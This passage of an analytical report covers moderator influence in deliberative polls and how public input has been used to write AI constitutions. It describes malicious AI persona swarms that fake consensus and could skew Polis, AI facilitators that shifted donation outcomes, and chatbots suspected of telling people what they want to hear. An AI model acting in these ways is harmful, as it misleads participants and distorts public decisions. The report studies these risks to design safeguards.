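Moderators who argued for the less popular option raised support for it. With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for one long final paper over a series of short ones, and support was about 20 points higher when the moderator argued for the long paper. On exams, 94% of students with a neutral moderator wanted a midterm and a final, and support was about 20 points lower when the moderator argued for a single exam on the whole course. Moderators who backed the more popular option had less room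 to change the vote, and the evidence that they did is weak.

These figures are less certain than the paper implies. Spada and Vreeland analysed the votes as if they were independent, but everyone in a group heard the same moderator. With a similarity of 0.1 within groups, 107 votes are equivalent to about 79 independent ones, using the formula from the section on deliberative polls. The moderators were also graduate students, and undergraduates may be unusually ready to defer to them. Because a partisan moderator gave both an opinion and an argument for it, the experiment can't show which persuaded people.

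Moderators elsewhere have fewer restrictions. One of the two researchers sat in on weekly budget meetings in Porto Alegre and saw moderators interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and even threaten participants. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where civil society leaders and public officials moderated the discussions. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own. Humphreys et al. recorded the moderators' views a week after the discussions, so the groups may have influenced some moderators, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large effect.

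In Tanzania, by contrast, Sandefur and colleagues found that participants' opinions did not move towards those of their facilitator. They held a two-day deliberative poll on what the country should do with its newly discovered natural gas, and randomly matched facilitators with groups of about 15 people. The facilitators encouraged people to speak but kept their own opinions to themselves. As usual in a deliberative poll, groups didn't have to agree and final answers were private. The facilitators also described the mood of their groups without slanting it towards their own views, which is some evidence that a person with opinions can still write a fair summary.

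The Tanzanian and São Tomé results differ in more than one respect, so it isn't clear which precaution was responsible. Most likely it was that facilitators kept their opinions to themselves. Farrar and colleagues (2009), whom Spada and Vreeland cite, compared active with passive moderators, none of whom gave an opinion, and found no reliable difference in participants' policy views. How much a moderator intervenes may therefore matter less than whether participants can tell what the moderator thinks.

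### Briefings, experts and the direction of change

The Tanzanian poll also tested the effect of a briefing. Some participants only watched a documentary about natural gas, while others watched it and then deliberated. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only the deliberators' opinions changed measurably. A neutral video alone may therefore do little to steer people, though a slanted one still might. The result also seems to conflict with Goodin and Niemeyer's research on citizens' juries, in which attitudes changed most while people were gathering information and reflecting.

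The deliberators also questioned a panel of experts, and the experiment can't separate the panel's effect from that of the group discussions. Support for paying gas revenue directly to citizens fell sharply among deliberators, which brought them closer to the Tanzanian policy elites polled separately. The deliberators may have heard good arguments against the payments or adopted the experts' opinions. Randomly assigning facilitators doesn't help here, because a panel that speaks to everyone can move every group in the same direction.

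Critics on both sides of politics have suspected that organised deliberation is inherently biased. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) quotes Richard Posner, an American judge, who sensed "a power grab by the articulate class". It also quotes the progressive economist Dean Baker, who dismissed a series of budget forums with a conservative funder as a "propaganda exercise".

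Gastil and colleagues collected 65 survey statements on which participants in deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark had significantly changed their minds, and coded each statement for the values it expressed. Opinion tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions. This may be because a process built around equal speaking rights and the common good brings those values to mind. It may also be because some conservative opinions, such as blaming people for their own misfortune, are uncomfortable to express in front of strangers.

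However, the shifts were strongest on factual statements, so people may simply have learned something. The full data weren't public, so Gastil and colleagues could see only the statements on which opinion had changed and couldn't say how often deliberation left opinion unchanged. Their result gives a developer reason to check for a consistent lean across many questions, but it doesn't show that deliberation is biased.

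### Chatbots move opinion in much the same way

Some organisers may want participants to discuss an issue with a chatbot, which could be biased. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of chatbots with that of four deliberative polls that Stanford held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, including the American part of Meta's chatbot poll.

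The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly gave each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The topics covered 65 proposals from the polls. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

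About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Average support tended to rise more on proposals where deliberation in the polls had also raised it more. This association was significant for both the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (*p* = 0.01). There was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel.

This is reassuring, because a model that pushed its developer's opinions would have no particular reason to reproduce the pattern of a deliberative poll. But a correlation ignores any push that is the same on every proposal. Suppose four proposals would each loosen restrictions on chatbots:

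| Proposal | Shift in the deliberative poll | Shift with an even-handed chatbot | Shift with a biased chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| D | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

The biased chatbot adds 0.4 to support for every proposal, which turns two decreases in support into increases, yet both chatbots' shifts correlate perfectly with the poll's. Researchers therefore also have to compare the size and direction of the shifts. A correlation across dozens of proposals could also hide a strong bias on one of them. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually, and are especially worried by those that would benefit the model's developer.

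The polls themselves may lean one way. Experts chose what went into the briefings, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this with perfect neutrality. If the models learned from the same kinds of sources the experts used, both could be biased in the same direction, which would inflate the correlation. Comparing models with each other might not reveal this bias, because all six had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

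The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but did not shrink after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. Their participants talked to a model one-on-one, so the results provide little evidence about how a model would behave as a group's moderator.

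### When AI runs the discussion

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied AI moderators in live text discussions. In the larger of their two experiments, 675 people in groups of three decided how to divide real donations. Each group had three five-minute discussions, each about a different set of three charities. One discussion had no facilitator, one had an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one had an AI facilitator that followed a set of principles, such as asking for reasons when people agreed too quickly. Participants privately stated their preferred split before and after each discussion.

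The facilitators made no significant difference to agreement, which was already high without them, but they changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising facilitator, and 5.5 points less with the one that followed principles, than in discussions without a facilitator. These changes are sizeable, given that a charity's average share was a third of the budget.

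The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators, chance would probably produce one difference significant at the 5% level. But both differences had *p* < 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeatedly restating the splits participants had proposed. If so, even an honest summary can steer a group without the organiser intending it.

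Participants liked the facilitators and often said that they made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts show that speaking turns were about as unequal as before and that people sent slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues warn that people trusted the process more in the rounds where the AI most influenced the outcome. In their smaller experiment, which gave three models only minimal instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words per discussion while the three participants together wrote 116.

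A moderator can also change the discussion without changing the decision. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 live groups chose a city for a sporting event, when no member had all the relevant information. Groups had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, a human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI facilitator got the least active members to participate more, so groups shared more information, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly affected which city they chose. Small shifts in opinion may be easier to detect when people divide money than when they pick one winner.

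An AI mediator that drafts group statements has more control over the wording. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine could treat people unfairly through the range of drafts it writes, its predictions of how each person would rank them, or the rule that combines the rankings. The organisers can publish and debate the rule, but errors in the drafts and predictions are harder to see. In tests, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them. After participants criticised these statements, the revised versions gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. A developer might welcome this extra weight, but should decide on it deliberately and tell participants.

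*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that asking another AI model to check a summary is not yet a good safeguard. When general-purpose models rated summaries using the same instructions as human judges, their ratings never correlated with the humans' by more than 0.4. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The paper's analysis also found that the order in which the model reads people's opinions had no meaningful effect on summaries. However, its introduction mentions such a bias, and the paper is sometimes cited as evidence for it, as in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*.

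### Participants who don't exist

Outsiders can try to steer a consultation by posing as members of the public. In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in the journal *Science* about "malicious AI swarms", which are unrelated to the puck-based swarms. According to a summary by City St George's, the London university where one of the researchers works, one operator could run many AI personas that join communities and adapt to the people in them, each with its own memory, identity and style. Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to spot because they posted identical messages, but these personas could vary what they write while working towards the same goal.

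The researchers worry less about false claims than about false consensus, the impression that everyone is saying the same thing. Live methods are more exposed to this than static polls. A fake participant in a poll adds one false answer, but in a live discussion or a vote with a running total, it can also change the answers of real people, who may take it as evidence of what others think. In Polis, a block of fake accounts could also keep a widely supported statement off the list of common ground by opposing it, if the software treated them as an opinion group.

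Identity checks can limit each person to one place, and the *Science* article recommends verification that protects privacy. Privacy matters in a consultation on sensitive questions because people may not answer honestly if they have to give their names. But checks can't stop a real person from pasting in text from a chatbot or following a campaign's instructions. Tessler and colleagues add that participants who use an AI mediator repeatedly may learn how to misrepresent their opinions to get the statement they want. They recommend red teaming, in which testers try to manipulate the system before anyone relies on it.

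Random selection helps because outsiders can't send in as many supporters as they like. It works less well when most people decline the invitation. In Meta's chatbot poll, 9.4% of the people surveyed went on to deliberate. If 1% of those surveyed had been fake or part of an organised campaign, and all of them had accepted, they would have made up almost 10% of the participants. Organisers should therefore draw the sample from a list that is hard to join more than once, such as an official population register, and try to get ordinary people to accept.

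### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Independent organisers are an obvious precaution, particularly when a company asks the public about its own products. None of the experiments described here compares an independent organiser with an interested one, so the case for independence rests on organisers' incentives. Independence is also a matter of degree. For example, Fishkin, who owns the Deliberative Polling trademark, is one of the researchers who reported the favourable Tanzanian results.

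Stanford's advisory committees check that briefings cover the competing arguments, but a committee's members can share a blind spot. A developer could test for this by having two teams with opposing views each write a briefing, and randomly assigning one of the two to each group. If the groups' final answers were similar, critics would find it harder to blame the briefing. If they differed, the developer would know that the result depended on who wrote the briefing.

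There is better evidence for using parallel groups with different facilitators. Sandefur and colleagues could check for facilitator effects only because they used random matching. The check also needs enough facilitators, and AI facilitation can easily make it useless, because a thousand rooms that use the same model effectively have one facilitator. Any slant in that model will appear in every room and look like public agreement. The developer should run some rooms with other models and some with none, as Parisi and colleagues did when they compared AI facilitators with unaided discussion.

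If organisers publish their data and code, outsiders can look for problems that the organisers missed or didn't want to find. Hewitt and colleagues released theirs, and the Tanzanian data are also public. For a constitution, the release should include the moderators' instructions, any prompts given to AI models, and the opinions behind each summary, with personal details removed. Outsiders could not check a puck-based swarm this way if its weighting were proprietary.

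Rules about speaking may protect people with minority views from other participants, though perhaps not from the moderator. Some of the Yale groups had to let everyone speak once before anyone could speak twice. In the first discussion, this rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, regardless of what the moderator said, but it had no significant effect in the second.

A secret ballot protects people who disagree with the group or its moderator. In a student project, Borne (2023) compared secret ballots with a show of hands for choosing local public investments in Cabo Delgado, Mozambique, and found that the secret ballots matched the interests of the wider population better. But the Yale students also voted in secret, and their moderators still shifted the vote by about 20 points. A secret ballot can't undo the influence of a moderator who has already persuaded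 people, so the organisers also have to control what the moderator says before the vote.

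## From group answers to a constitution for an AI system

Suppose the moderators stay neutral and 72% of participants privately vote against unrequested moral commentary. The developer can't train a model on that percentage, so somebody still has to decide which principles go into the constitution, how to word them, and what the chatbot should do when two of them conflict. If the developer's staff do this alone, even a fair consultation can produce a text that the participants wouldn't recognise as reflecting their views.

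### Six stages of drafting

The work falls into six stages, which need different things from a method:

1. Proposing: people suggest principles. The method has to reach many kinds of people and let them use their own words, because a principle that nobody suggests can't win later.
2. Ranking: people say how much they want each principle. This calls for private answers on a common scale and a counting rule that the organisers fix in advance.
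3. Resolving conflicts: people decide what should happen when two popular principles clash, such as staying neutral about polygyny and pointing out harm to women. They need time, reasons from both sides and facts about the likely consequences.
4. Wording: drafters turn the decisions into text. Participants have to check that the text means what they meant, and the developer has to check that a model interprets it the same way.
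5. Approving: people accept or reject the whole text. The voters should include people who had no part in writing it.
6. Revising: the developer asks again later. It has to repeat some questions word for word, or it won't know whether opinion has changed or only the question.

Showing participants each other's input can help at one stage and do damage at the next. Reading other people's proposals while the list is still open may remind someone of a problem they had forgotten, but seeing other people's ratings at the ranking stage can cause herding.

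### How staff turned public statements into principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from the public, and they believe they were the first to do so. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because trial runs without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

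Moderators then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything off topic. They also removed requests they thought a constitution couldn't meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to report anything. Many models can now send emails and fill in forms, so a developer repeating the exercise would have to put that statement to the vote.

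The researchers then ranked statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies the levels of agreement in the two opinion groups. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement could reach it with support from about 85% of both groups, or from 95% of one and 76% of the other. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off.

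The researchers matched the lengths of the two constitutions so that the usual training method would work and they could compare the two models fairly. Those are good reasons in an experiment, but they meant that the length of the company's own document determined how much agreement a public principle needed. With room for 150 ideas, some of the excluded statements would have become part of "the public's constitution" even if no one had changed their vote.

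Finally, staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two replies. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also combined a statement asking for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with one asking for information "in an honest manner". To limit their own influence, several people did the merging separately and then settled their differences. Even so, participants had voted only on the original statements.

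The participants agreed about most things. The researchers measured division on each statement like this:

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The median was 0.25, which is what a statement gets if 85% agree and 10% disagree. Some of this agreement is probably due to the statements being so general. Few people want a disrespectful chatbot, but people may disagree about whether unprompted criticism of polygyny is disrespectful. The researchers acknowledge that people can support the same principle and want different things from it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so the project skipped the third stage.

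### What the public's text changed in the model

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's text put more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and helping people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution, and got these results:

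| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 (±9.1) | 8 (±9.2) |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 (±8.9) | 22 (±8.9) |

The last two rows use Elo scores, which come from people choosing between two models' replies. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. The paper's table calls the last row "harmfulness", but in its text a higher score is better. Public input therefore did not reduce the model's ability, and it reduced how harmless people found the model by a little at most.

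The model with the public constitution also showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, which included age, religion and disability. The difference was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the comparison used only one model for each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

In a test of political opinions, the publicly trained model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans, from the most liberal to the most conservative. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer opinion polls the way people do. A developer therefore shouldn't judge a public constitution by whether the model shares the public's views.

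The same emphasis on objectivity made the model more likely to answer when there was good evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer. Examples like this suggest the text influenced the model's behaviour, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

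### Asking about replies instead of principles

OpenAI took a different approach that makes easy agreement less likely. It had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. For its August 2025 survey, it chose prompts on which people could reasonably disagree and asked participants to rank four actual replies to each. Three of the replies represented different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants didn't read the Model Spec.

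To compare people's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to it. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

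The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. The Spec also leaves room for interpretation, and another model might have applied it differently. A developer could estimate the effect of the training by having the ranker rank the replies without the Spec. If it still agreed with people 75% of the time, the Spec would have added only five percentage points.

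OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated version missed this. The automated version also favours wording that works on one particular ranker, even if people would understand it differently. However, no researcher could read the answers of a million people.

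The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives examples of what happened to them:

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | Clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
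| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Put off | Needed more research and better safeguards |

Many participants supported the second and third proposals, and OpenAI already intended to allow the erotica eventually. The adopted example changed little about how the model was supposed to behave. The other two proposals would have changed more, but one was postponed and the other rejected. OpenAI had also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority in the Spec. A survey like this can find unclear wording, but participants had little power over the rules that mattered most.

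### Criteria that lose the argument on the way

The CoVal criteria came from the same survey. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to filter out unclear and irrelevant entries, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn the manager about the legal risks. They gave positive ratings to both "a clear moral objection" and a "neutral, non‑judgmental tone".

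The short list for that prompt contains neither. It keeps the legal warning, a challenge to sexist stereotypes, the business case for women leaders and advice against encouraging men-only job adverts. As with the Senegal prompt, keeping only compatible criteria tends to discard the conflicts that a constitution has to settle.

For scoring replies, this hardly mattered. The researchers had language models write new replies to 140 of the prompts, and compared the order implied by the criteria with the participants' combined ranking. The full list put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the short list 76%. The two lists agreed with each other on about 90% of pairs. (These figures are higher than the success rate for individual people's choices, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people.)

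A developer who only needs to score a model's replies can therefore use the short list. Someone writing a constitution should start from the full list and look for pairs of well-supported criteria that can't both be met. They would also have to generalise, since a criterion about polygyny and another about hiring don't make a rule about when chatbots should moralise.

### Deriving principles from people's reasons

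In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) tried to make that generalisation more reliable. Earlier software derived principles from people's choices between replies without knowing their reasons, but the same choice can have several explanations. In their example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase this in English, and a longer one politely asks what the two words mean. People preferred the longer reply. From that choice alone, software might derive a principle favouring detail, but people wrote that the shorter reply was snarky and dismissive.

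The researchers' method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each person's reasons as general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. The software scores the summaries and keeps the best.

They used this to get five principles from people's reasons for choosing between replies. They got another five from PRISM's survey answers about how AI should behave in general. For comparison, they used the older method to produce ten principles from choices alone.

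Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 rated the new one higher and 2 rated the old one higher.

However, the comparison doesn't show how much the reasons helped, because the older method also lacked the general survey answers, which may explain most of the difference. All 70 of the participants' explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the general answers but only 0.7% of people's reasons for choosing a reply. A fairer test would compare reasons with choices alone, using the same dataset.

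People comparing ordinary replies rarely think about dangers that the replies don't contain, so a developer who only asks for comparisons will hear a lot about style and little about safety. At the proposing stage, the developer should also ask people what they want from AI in general.

Another 50 people rated principles one at a time. They showed no significant preference for the new ones and rated the old ones slightly higher on fairness. A constitution can therefore be much better or worse than its individual principles suggest, depending on what it covers and omits. A developer also can't learn from separate votes how many people accept the whole text without asking them about it. If 80% of people accept each of ten principles, and their opinions on each are independent, only about 11% accept all ten (0.8¹⁰). Real opinions aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be higher.

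The researchers also trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They coded the replies themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the model with the new constitution, compared with 37% for the other. Bell and colleagues still regard their constitutions as drafts. The software's scores don't count as public support, because the participants never saw the principles it scored. They recommend that developers check a draft with the people it affects before using it.

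### What current constitutions leave for the public to decide

Anthropic's current constitution, announced in January 2026, is very different from a list of 95 short instructions. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that it is 84 pages long and is meant to give Claude "good judgment" instead of a fixed set of rules. Anthropic staff wrote it, with feedback from people outside the company.

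In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's writers, gives his personal view that the document is less like a law for the model to obey than a guide to raising it. He says its most important use is in creating and grading training data. He adds that writing it in one place forces the company to notice tensions between commitments that different teams might otherwise have made separately.

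This makes public input harder to use. Few participants would read 84 pages, and staff can't simply add a popular sentence to a text whose parts depend on one another. Votes on separate principles also don't reveal the tensions the writers are trying to find.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. It argues that more capable models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The October 2026 revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and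 practice.

A public vote on those five values would be of little use, because almost everyone would approve of all five. People disagree about what the values require. Both sides of the polygyny argument could appeal to "care", one for the women affected and the other for a user who doesn't want a lecture. The broader the text, the more useful it is to ask people about particular cases.

These cases could also go into the document. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard situations. The developer could find better ones by surveying people and picking the prompts on which they disagree. Participants in a deliberative poll could then discuss these prompts, and the developer could publish the result with the main reasons on each side. The developer could leave other cases out of the document to check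 whether a model trained on it behaves as participants wanted in situations it hasn't seen.

### Matching methods to stages

The table below suggests a method for each stage. The costs, and the times for surveys and votes, are rough estimates based on the staff and participant time involved:

| Stage | Method | Cost | Time | Group size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Open survey questions, AI interviews, or Polis without the live picture | Low | Under an hour per person, over a week or two | 1,000 or more | Somebody has to sort and merge the answers |
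| Ranking | Private ratings of principles and replies, with a rule that gives minorities a fair share of the list | Low | About an hour per person | About 1,000 | Many answers to hard questions are unstable |
| Resolving conflicts | Deliberative poll with a private final ballot | High | A weekend, after weeks or months of preparation | Several hundred, in groups of about ten | Participants may end up disagreeing with the wider public |
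| Wording | Drafts from staff or an AI mediator, which participants criticise and rank | Medium | About 15 minutes per question | Many groups of about five | Drafts can be bland or leave out a point |
| Approving | Private vote by newcomers on a summary of the text and on the model's replies | Medium | About an hour per person | About 1,000 | Few people will read the full text |
| Revising | The ranking survey again, with some of the same people and questions | Low | Every year or two | About 1,000 | Changes in the sample can look like changes in values |

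Gathering proposals from a large group is no longer very difficult. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how an AI interviewer collected people's hopes and fears in 159 countries and 70 languages in one week. All of them already used Claude, so a developer would also have to look for people who avoid chatbots. Chatbots can affect those people too, for example when an employer uses one to write about them.

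The ranking and approving stages rely on static polls because the developer needs to know what each person thinks. Live discussion is most worthwhile for resolving conflicts between principles. Someone who has rated both neutrality and protecting women at 9 out of 10 hasn't yet said which should give way, and may not have thought about it. OpenAI lists as a limitation of its survey that participants judged behaviour without weighing one principle against another.

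A rule's wording needs testing on readers as well as discussion. The developer could show the draft rule to 200 newcomers and ask what it tells the chatbot to do in each of ten situations. If half of them think that "avoid unrequested moral commentary" forbids mentioning a legal risk and half don't, the drafters need to clarify the wording. The developer can also give a model the same test. When people and the model interpret the rule differently, the developer should ask the participants which interpretation they agree with.

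The remaining methods have smaller roles. A conversational swarm could collect reasons and suggestions at the proposing stage, provided that participants also answer in private. Forecasts from a market or a panel could supply facts for the deliberative poll. A puck-based swarm is hard to fit into the process because it records a joint answer under time pressure, without reasons. It might help a drafting group choose quickly between two wordings that everyone has already accepted.

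These matches rest mostly on evidence from other subjects. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor OpenAI's survey gave the same questions to a live group. Meta's chatbot poll came closer, since its control group answered the deliberators' questionnaire without discussion, but it didn't test other live methods. *Collective Constitutional AI* suggests checking whether several methods lead to the same principles. A developer could do this with 20 contested cases by randomly assigning people to a survey, a deliberative poll or an AI mediator, then asking everyone the same questions privately a month later.

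### Whether public input should bind the developer

Even a perfect process may change nothing if the developer can ignore the result. OpenAI kept the final say in its project, as it did with the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Lawfare objects that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, don't come from a democratic process that would signal people's consent. There is also no independent judge to settle disputes about what the text means.

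OpenAI's main reason for keeping control is that participants judged single replies, so they couldn't see everything that mattered. One persuasive message to one voter may seem harmless, but the company has to consider what happens if somebody requests ten million of them. Its reviewers also asked whether the model could reliably work out what a user intended, and whether a change was practical to deploy.

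Those concerns are serious, and a public vote can't enable a model to recognise a 15-year-old who claims to be 30. But most of them rest on facts that a developer could explain to participants. If people want tailored political content only because nobody has mentioned mass manipulation, the developer could brief them, let them discuss it, and hold another vote. The company's argument is then a reason to choose a deliberative poll over a survey, and only partly a reason to overrule the public. The case for overruling the public becomes much stronger if the company has to keep some facts secret, such as how people get round its safeguards.

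But a developer earns money when people use its chatbot, so it may be too quick to call an unpopular or expensive rule impractical. Outsiders can't easily tell a sincere safety objection from a commercial one when the same company collects the answers, reviews them and announces the result.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang make a related argument about a bigger decision, the pace of AI development. They propose that a citizens' assembly help set it. Ordinary people who reflect the make-up of the population would study the issue and reach conclusions together. The assembly would represent humanity as a whole and be independent of AI companies and governments.

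Landemore and Tang start from the "stag hunt", a situation in game theory where hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each can also leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after it. In Landemore and Tang's view, AI companies and governments are in the same position. They would all do better if everyone slowed down, but each fears that the others won't. They need assurance, which requires a way to check on one another and a witness they all trust. Evaluators can't provide that if the companies engage them and set the limits they judge by.

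The essay's point about trust also applies to constitutions, though the essay isn't about their content. A consultation in which the company picks the prompts and reviews the proposals has the same weakness as a company evaluating itself by its own standards. The stag hunt may apply too. Every developer might want its chatbot to give users unwelcome but important information, yet fear losing users to a rival that flatters them. An assembly could remove that fear if all the developers adopted its rules.

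But common rules would reduce the variety of constitutions, which Carlsmith values because it lets users choose between AI systems with different characters. A mistake in a binding assembly's rules would also affect every model at once. The case for binding rules is stronger when a model's behaviour harms people other than its user. Users who dislike a chatbot's moral commentary can switch to another, but the victims of mass manipulation can't protect themselves that way, so it matters more that every chatbot refuses to help with it.

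It is also unclear which public's answers should bind an AI system. Anthropic's 1,002 participants were all American, and OpenAI's had to be able to read English, so a majority in either sample has no obvious right to decide how a chatbot discusses marriage in Senegal.

Governments could give public decisions some force without making them compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a council whose constitutions would become a condition of US federal contracts. Companies could refuse and lose the business. According to the proposal, few are likely to do so, and other large customers are likely to prefer models that meet the same standard. Developers could still offer different models to everyone else.

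Another worry is that a binding text would be hard to correct. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* argues that it is far too early to make Anthropic's document difficult to amend, since it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. This is a good argument against requiring a two-thirds vote for every change, but a weaker one against binding public decisions, because those could expire after a year unless a new sample of people renewed them.

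A developer that isn't ready to give up the final say could limit it in advance. Before asking the public, it would publish the options it considers safe and feasible, and promise to adopt whichever one wins. For the Senegal question, these might be silence, a brief mention of the drawbacks, and a full discussion. The developer would keep its veto over dangerous options but would have to use it before it knew what people wanted. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could still have ruled out tailored political content, but it would have had to explain why before the survey, when participants could have considered its reasons.
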